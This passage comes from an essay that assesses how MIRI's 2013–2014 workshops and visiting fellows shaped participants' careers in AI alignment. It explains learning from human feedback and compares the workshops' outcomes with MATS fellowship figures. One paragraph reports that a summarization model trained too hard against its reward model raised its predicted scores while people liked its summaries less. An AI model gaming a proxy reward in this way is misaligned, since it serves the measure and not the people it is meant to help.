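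**Stuart Armstrong** was already at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when he attended two workshops in 2013, and he kept writing about AI's goals there for years. He later co-founded the company Aligned AI. **Ramana Kumar**, who had put one of Fallenstein's methods into a proof checker, later researched AI safety at DeepMind. Both had been paid research associates of MIRI.

In 2011, **Daniel Dewey** had written about how an AI could learn values. After the workshops he studied AI strategy at Oxford, then chose AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy. He is a doubtful case because a grant-maker does not do the research, though he may affect the field more than a researcher. **Andreas Stuhlmüller** co-founded Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to break hard questions into smaller ones that people can check, and then Elicit, a company that sells an AI research assistant. Ought's research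 could help people supervise a capable AI, but Elicit's product is mainly useful for reading scientific papers.

Six academics at the workshops carried on in their own fields. John Baez, Will Sawin and Jeremy Hahn are mathematicians, Kenny Easwaran and Catrin Campbell-Moore are philosophers who study probability, and Ilya Shpitser works on cause and effect in statistics. Sawin and Hahn had the ability to continue in alignment, since Sawin proved one of the main results of the July workshop and Hahn found the 90 per cent problem. But MIRI had chosen problems that people could enjoy without caring about AI, so it should have expected some of them to solve a problem and leave.

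Muehlhauser heard another reason from the researchers he most wanted to work with. He wrote in MIRI's review that their most common complaint was that the institute's work was not formal enough, or that understanding its descriptions took more effort than they were willing to spend. An established mathematician can choose from plenty of other problems that have an existing literature and colleagues who can judge an answer.

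### Learning from human feedback

Christiano, Leike, Stiennon and Hilton worked on training AI with human feedback, which became a standard part of building chatbots. Christiano and Leike were listed first and second on a 2017 paper from OpenAI and DeepMind on learning from human preferences. Stiennon led a 2020 OpenAI paper that applied the method to summaries, with Christiano as a co-author.

The method is meant for tasks that people can judge but cannot easily define. Nobody can write down an exact formula for a good backflip, for example, but anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. In the 2017 paper, training went roughly like this:

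1. A simulated robot moves about, at first at random.
2. A person watches pairs of short clips and picks the better clip in each pair.
3. A second program, the reward model, learns to give every clip a score that fits the person's choices.
4. The robot practises to get high scores from the reward model.
5. The person judges clips of the new behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

The reward model has to turn choices into numbers. If r(A) and r(B) are its scores for two clips, it predicts the person's choice with the formula

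P(A is preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. If A scores one point more than B, it is about 73 per cent, and if A scores three points more, it is about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the actual choices as closely as possible. The robot learned its backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

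"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (Stiennon et al., 2020) used summaries of Reddit posts instead of clips. People preferred the trained model's summaries to the ones the posters had written. But when the researchers trained a model too hard to score well with the reward model, the predicted scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less. Thomas Colthurst's 2010 draft on Goodhart's law was about the same problem. The researchers limited it with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

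The method uses none of the workshops' mathematics, such as Löb's theorem, probabilities for mathematical statements or updateless decision theory, and it does not prove that a system is safe. It is closer in spirit to the problem Steinhardt had preferred in October 2013, which was how an AI could learn a goal that nobody had written down for it. Dario Amodei, another sceptic at that meeting, co-wrote both papers.

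The workshops may have helped some of the authors meet. Christiano and Stiennon are both on MIRI's lists for three workshops, in September 2013, December 2013 and May 2014. Stiennon was still at Google in November 2016, so the two had known each other for at least three years before they worked together at OpenAI. Long Ouyang, another author of the 2020 paper, came to a MIRI workshop on machine learning in April 2017. Christiano and Leike never appear on the same list, but MIRI listed only participants' institutions for some of its 2016 events.

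Patel's introduction gives Christiano slightly too much credit by saying he invented the method at OpenAI. Earlier researchers had trained simpler systems on people's comparisons, and Leike prototyped the method at DeepMind. The 2017 paper's contribution was to make the method work with deep neural networks, using a practical amount of human time.

### The visiting fellows

Eleven visiting fellows are known by name: the ten in the earlier table and Luke Muehlhauser, who came in 2011. At least three later did paid alignment work. Muehlhauser directed the institute, Kaj Sotala became a paid research associate, and Nick Tarleton joined the research staff in 2017, eight years after his first summer in the house.

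Two others are doubtful cases. Louie Helm was the institute's deputy director at the end of 2013, but MIRI's review lists him among its operations staff. Peter de Blanc wrote a 2011 paper on what should happen to an AI's goals when it changes its model of the world. The institute paid him a stipend as a fellow, but it is unclear whether it paid him afterwards.

The total is therefore three of eleven (27 per cent), or five of eleven if the doubtful cases are included. Almost none of the eleven pass the later tests. Sotala was a research associate in 2015, about five years after he arrived, but the exact months are uncertain. Muehlhauser had moved to GiveWell by five years after his arrival. None of the eleven has a confirmed alignment research post in late 2026.

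These percentages are very weak evidence about the programme as a whole, because most fellows' names are missing and the known ones are mainly people who wrote in public or stayed close to the institute. If there were 40 fellows and the 29 unidentified ones all went into unrelated work, the share who stayed in alignment would be 7.5 per cent rather than 27.

The count also leaves out what some fellows meant to achieve. Mike Blume told Kaj Sotala that he planned to pay for interns out of a programmer's salary. If he did, he may have been responsible for more research than a fellow who wrote one conference paper, but he would still fail all three tests.

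### What did the workshops cause?

At least six of the 14 were already interested in the problem before their first workshop. Herreshoff had worked with Yudkowsky on some of his early research between 2003 and 2009, Armstrong had attended the institute's decision theory workshop in 2010, and Critch, Fallenstein, LaVictoire and Soares already had ties to the institute. Christiano came to the first workshop with the idea that led to its result.

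The order in which people came supports the same conclusion. Of the eleven outsiders who had come by the end of April 2013, eight later did paid alignment work. Of the 23 who first came in July or later, only six are known to have done so. The careers of ten others in the later group are unknown, but even if all ten had gone into alignment, the group's share would be 70 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the early group. The difference probably arose because MIRI started with the people it knew best, since the early workshops can hardly have been so much better than the later ones.

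MIRI provided some of the paid work for nine of the 14, seven as staff and two as research associates, so their success on the first test partly reflects how many people MIRI could afford to hire. The workshops still mattered to them, because MIRI used the workshops to decide whom to hire. Soares, who joined the staff four months after his first workshop, is the clearest example. He might have found another way into the work, but there were very few jobs of this kind in 2014, so it would probably have taken him longer.

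Steinhardt is the clearest example of a participant whose later work doesn't seem to depend on the workshop he attended. He was already a doctoral student in a relevant field when he came to the April 2013 workshop. He disagreed with much of what he heard there, and then spent his career on problems closer to the ones he had recommended instead. The arguments with Yudkowsky may have sharpened his views.

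The strongest evidence for a wider effect comes from the dozen or so applicants whom the institute had barely known. Muehlhauser did not name them, but Leike, Hilton, Kumar, Stiennon and Demski all first came in the second half of that year. If all five were in this group, then about five of the dozen went on to work on alignment, which would be an impressive result for a few weeks of meetings. That is an upper limit, because some of the five may already have been in touch with MIRI, and students who apply to spend a week on Friendly AI are probably more interested in alignment than most logic students.

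Leike's and Hilton's careers show how hard it is to tell whether a workshop changed someone's career. Leike moved to Australia and to reinforcement learning within about a year and a half of the Oxford workshop. The workshop may have influenced him, or he may have already decided to work on AI and attended for that reason. Hilton spent the following years on set theory. If the workshop changed his career, it did so slowly, and by the time he worked at OpenAI there were many other reasons to be interested in alignment.

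Participants' own accounts are less useful than they could be, because MIRI surveyed first-time visitors on how happy they were to have come but did not ask what they would have done otherwise. Muehlhauser's disappointment at how little independent research followed may have been premature, because he wrote only a few months after most of the workshops, when Leike and Hilton were still students.

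MIRI could have run a better test by following up the 60 applicants it had judged promising by the end of 2013, of whom 23 had attended a workshop and 37 had not. It had their names and could have asked them five years later whether they had gone into alignment. If attendees had done so about as often as the others, the workshops would have changed few careers. If attendees had done so much more often, that would have been fairly good evidence of an effect, though not conclusive, since MIRI may have invited the most promising people first.

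On this evidence, the workshops more often found people already interested in alignment than persuaded people to take it up. Through them, several participants found jobs or colleagues sooner than they otherwise would have, and the workshops may have led a handful of students to the subject. Even a handful would have been valuable, because the meetings were cheap and one researcher as influential as Leike or Christiano would be worth many times their total cost. But Christiano had been writing about such problems before the institute invited him, and nobody can say what Leike would have done without the workshops.

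### Later fellowships

Later programmes have reported higher shares. MATS is a fellowship in which people do about twelve weeks of AI safety research with an experienced mentor. *Apply to MATS 9.0*, an advertisement for one of its rounds, says that 80 per cent of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety or security. That is nearly twice the workshops' 41 per cent. It also says that MATS had supported more than 450 researchers in three and a half years. That is thirteen times as many as came to the workshops.

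The comparison with MATS is loose for several reasons. People apply to MATS because they want a career in AI safety, whereas MIRI deliberately invited mathematicians and philosophers who might care only about the puzzle. MATS fellows spend twelve weeks on research, while most workshop participants spent one. MATS also counts security work, which the definition used here mostly leaves out. Its alumni had finished at most a few years before the figure appeared, whereas the workshop participants have had more than a decade to change careers.

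The number of jobs has changed even more. In 2014 someone who wanted a paid job in alignment research could apply to MIRI, a couple of groups at English universities, and hardly anyone else. The MATS advertisement lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and several nonprofits among its alumni's employers. A participant as keen and able as a MATS fellow could have failed to find a post in 2014, so the difference between 41 and 80 per cent is little evidence of which programme taught or chose people better.

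MATS's numbers also leave people out. *C8 — Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses a survey from the third quarter of 2025 that 123 alumni answered. It warns that replying was voluntary, that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to reply, and that alumni's opinions about what MATS did for them don't measure its effect.

A smaller MATS survey shows how much missing data can matter. In 2024, 36 fellows continued their research in a four-month extension. About five months after it ended, 18 of them had answered the survey, and 11 of those (61 per cent) were working full-time on AI safety. Three of the 18 had no job. The true share working full-time on AI safety was 31 per cent if none of the fellows who didn't answer were doing so, and 81 per cent if all of them were. The share of MIRI's participants who ever did paid alignment work is similarly uncertain. It is 41 per cent if none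 of the 12 whose careers are unknown did such work, and 76 per cent if all of them did.

The two programmes' figures are closer for founding organisations. According to the MATS advertisement, 10 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 co-founded AI safety or security start-ups. At least four of the 34 workshop participants, or 12 per cent, founded or co-founded similar organisations: Christiano (ARC), Steinhardt (Transluce), Stuhlmüller (Ought) and Armstrong (Aligned AI). The field had so few employers that people who wanted to work on alignment in their own way often had to found an organisation first.
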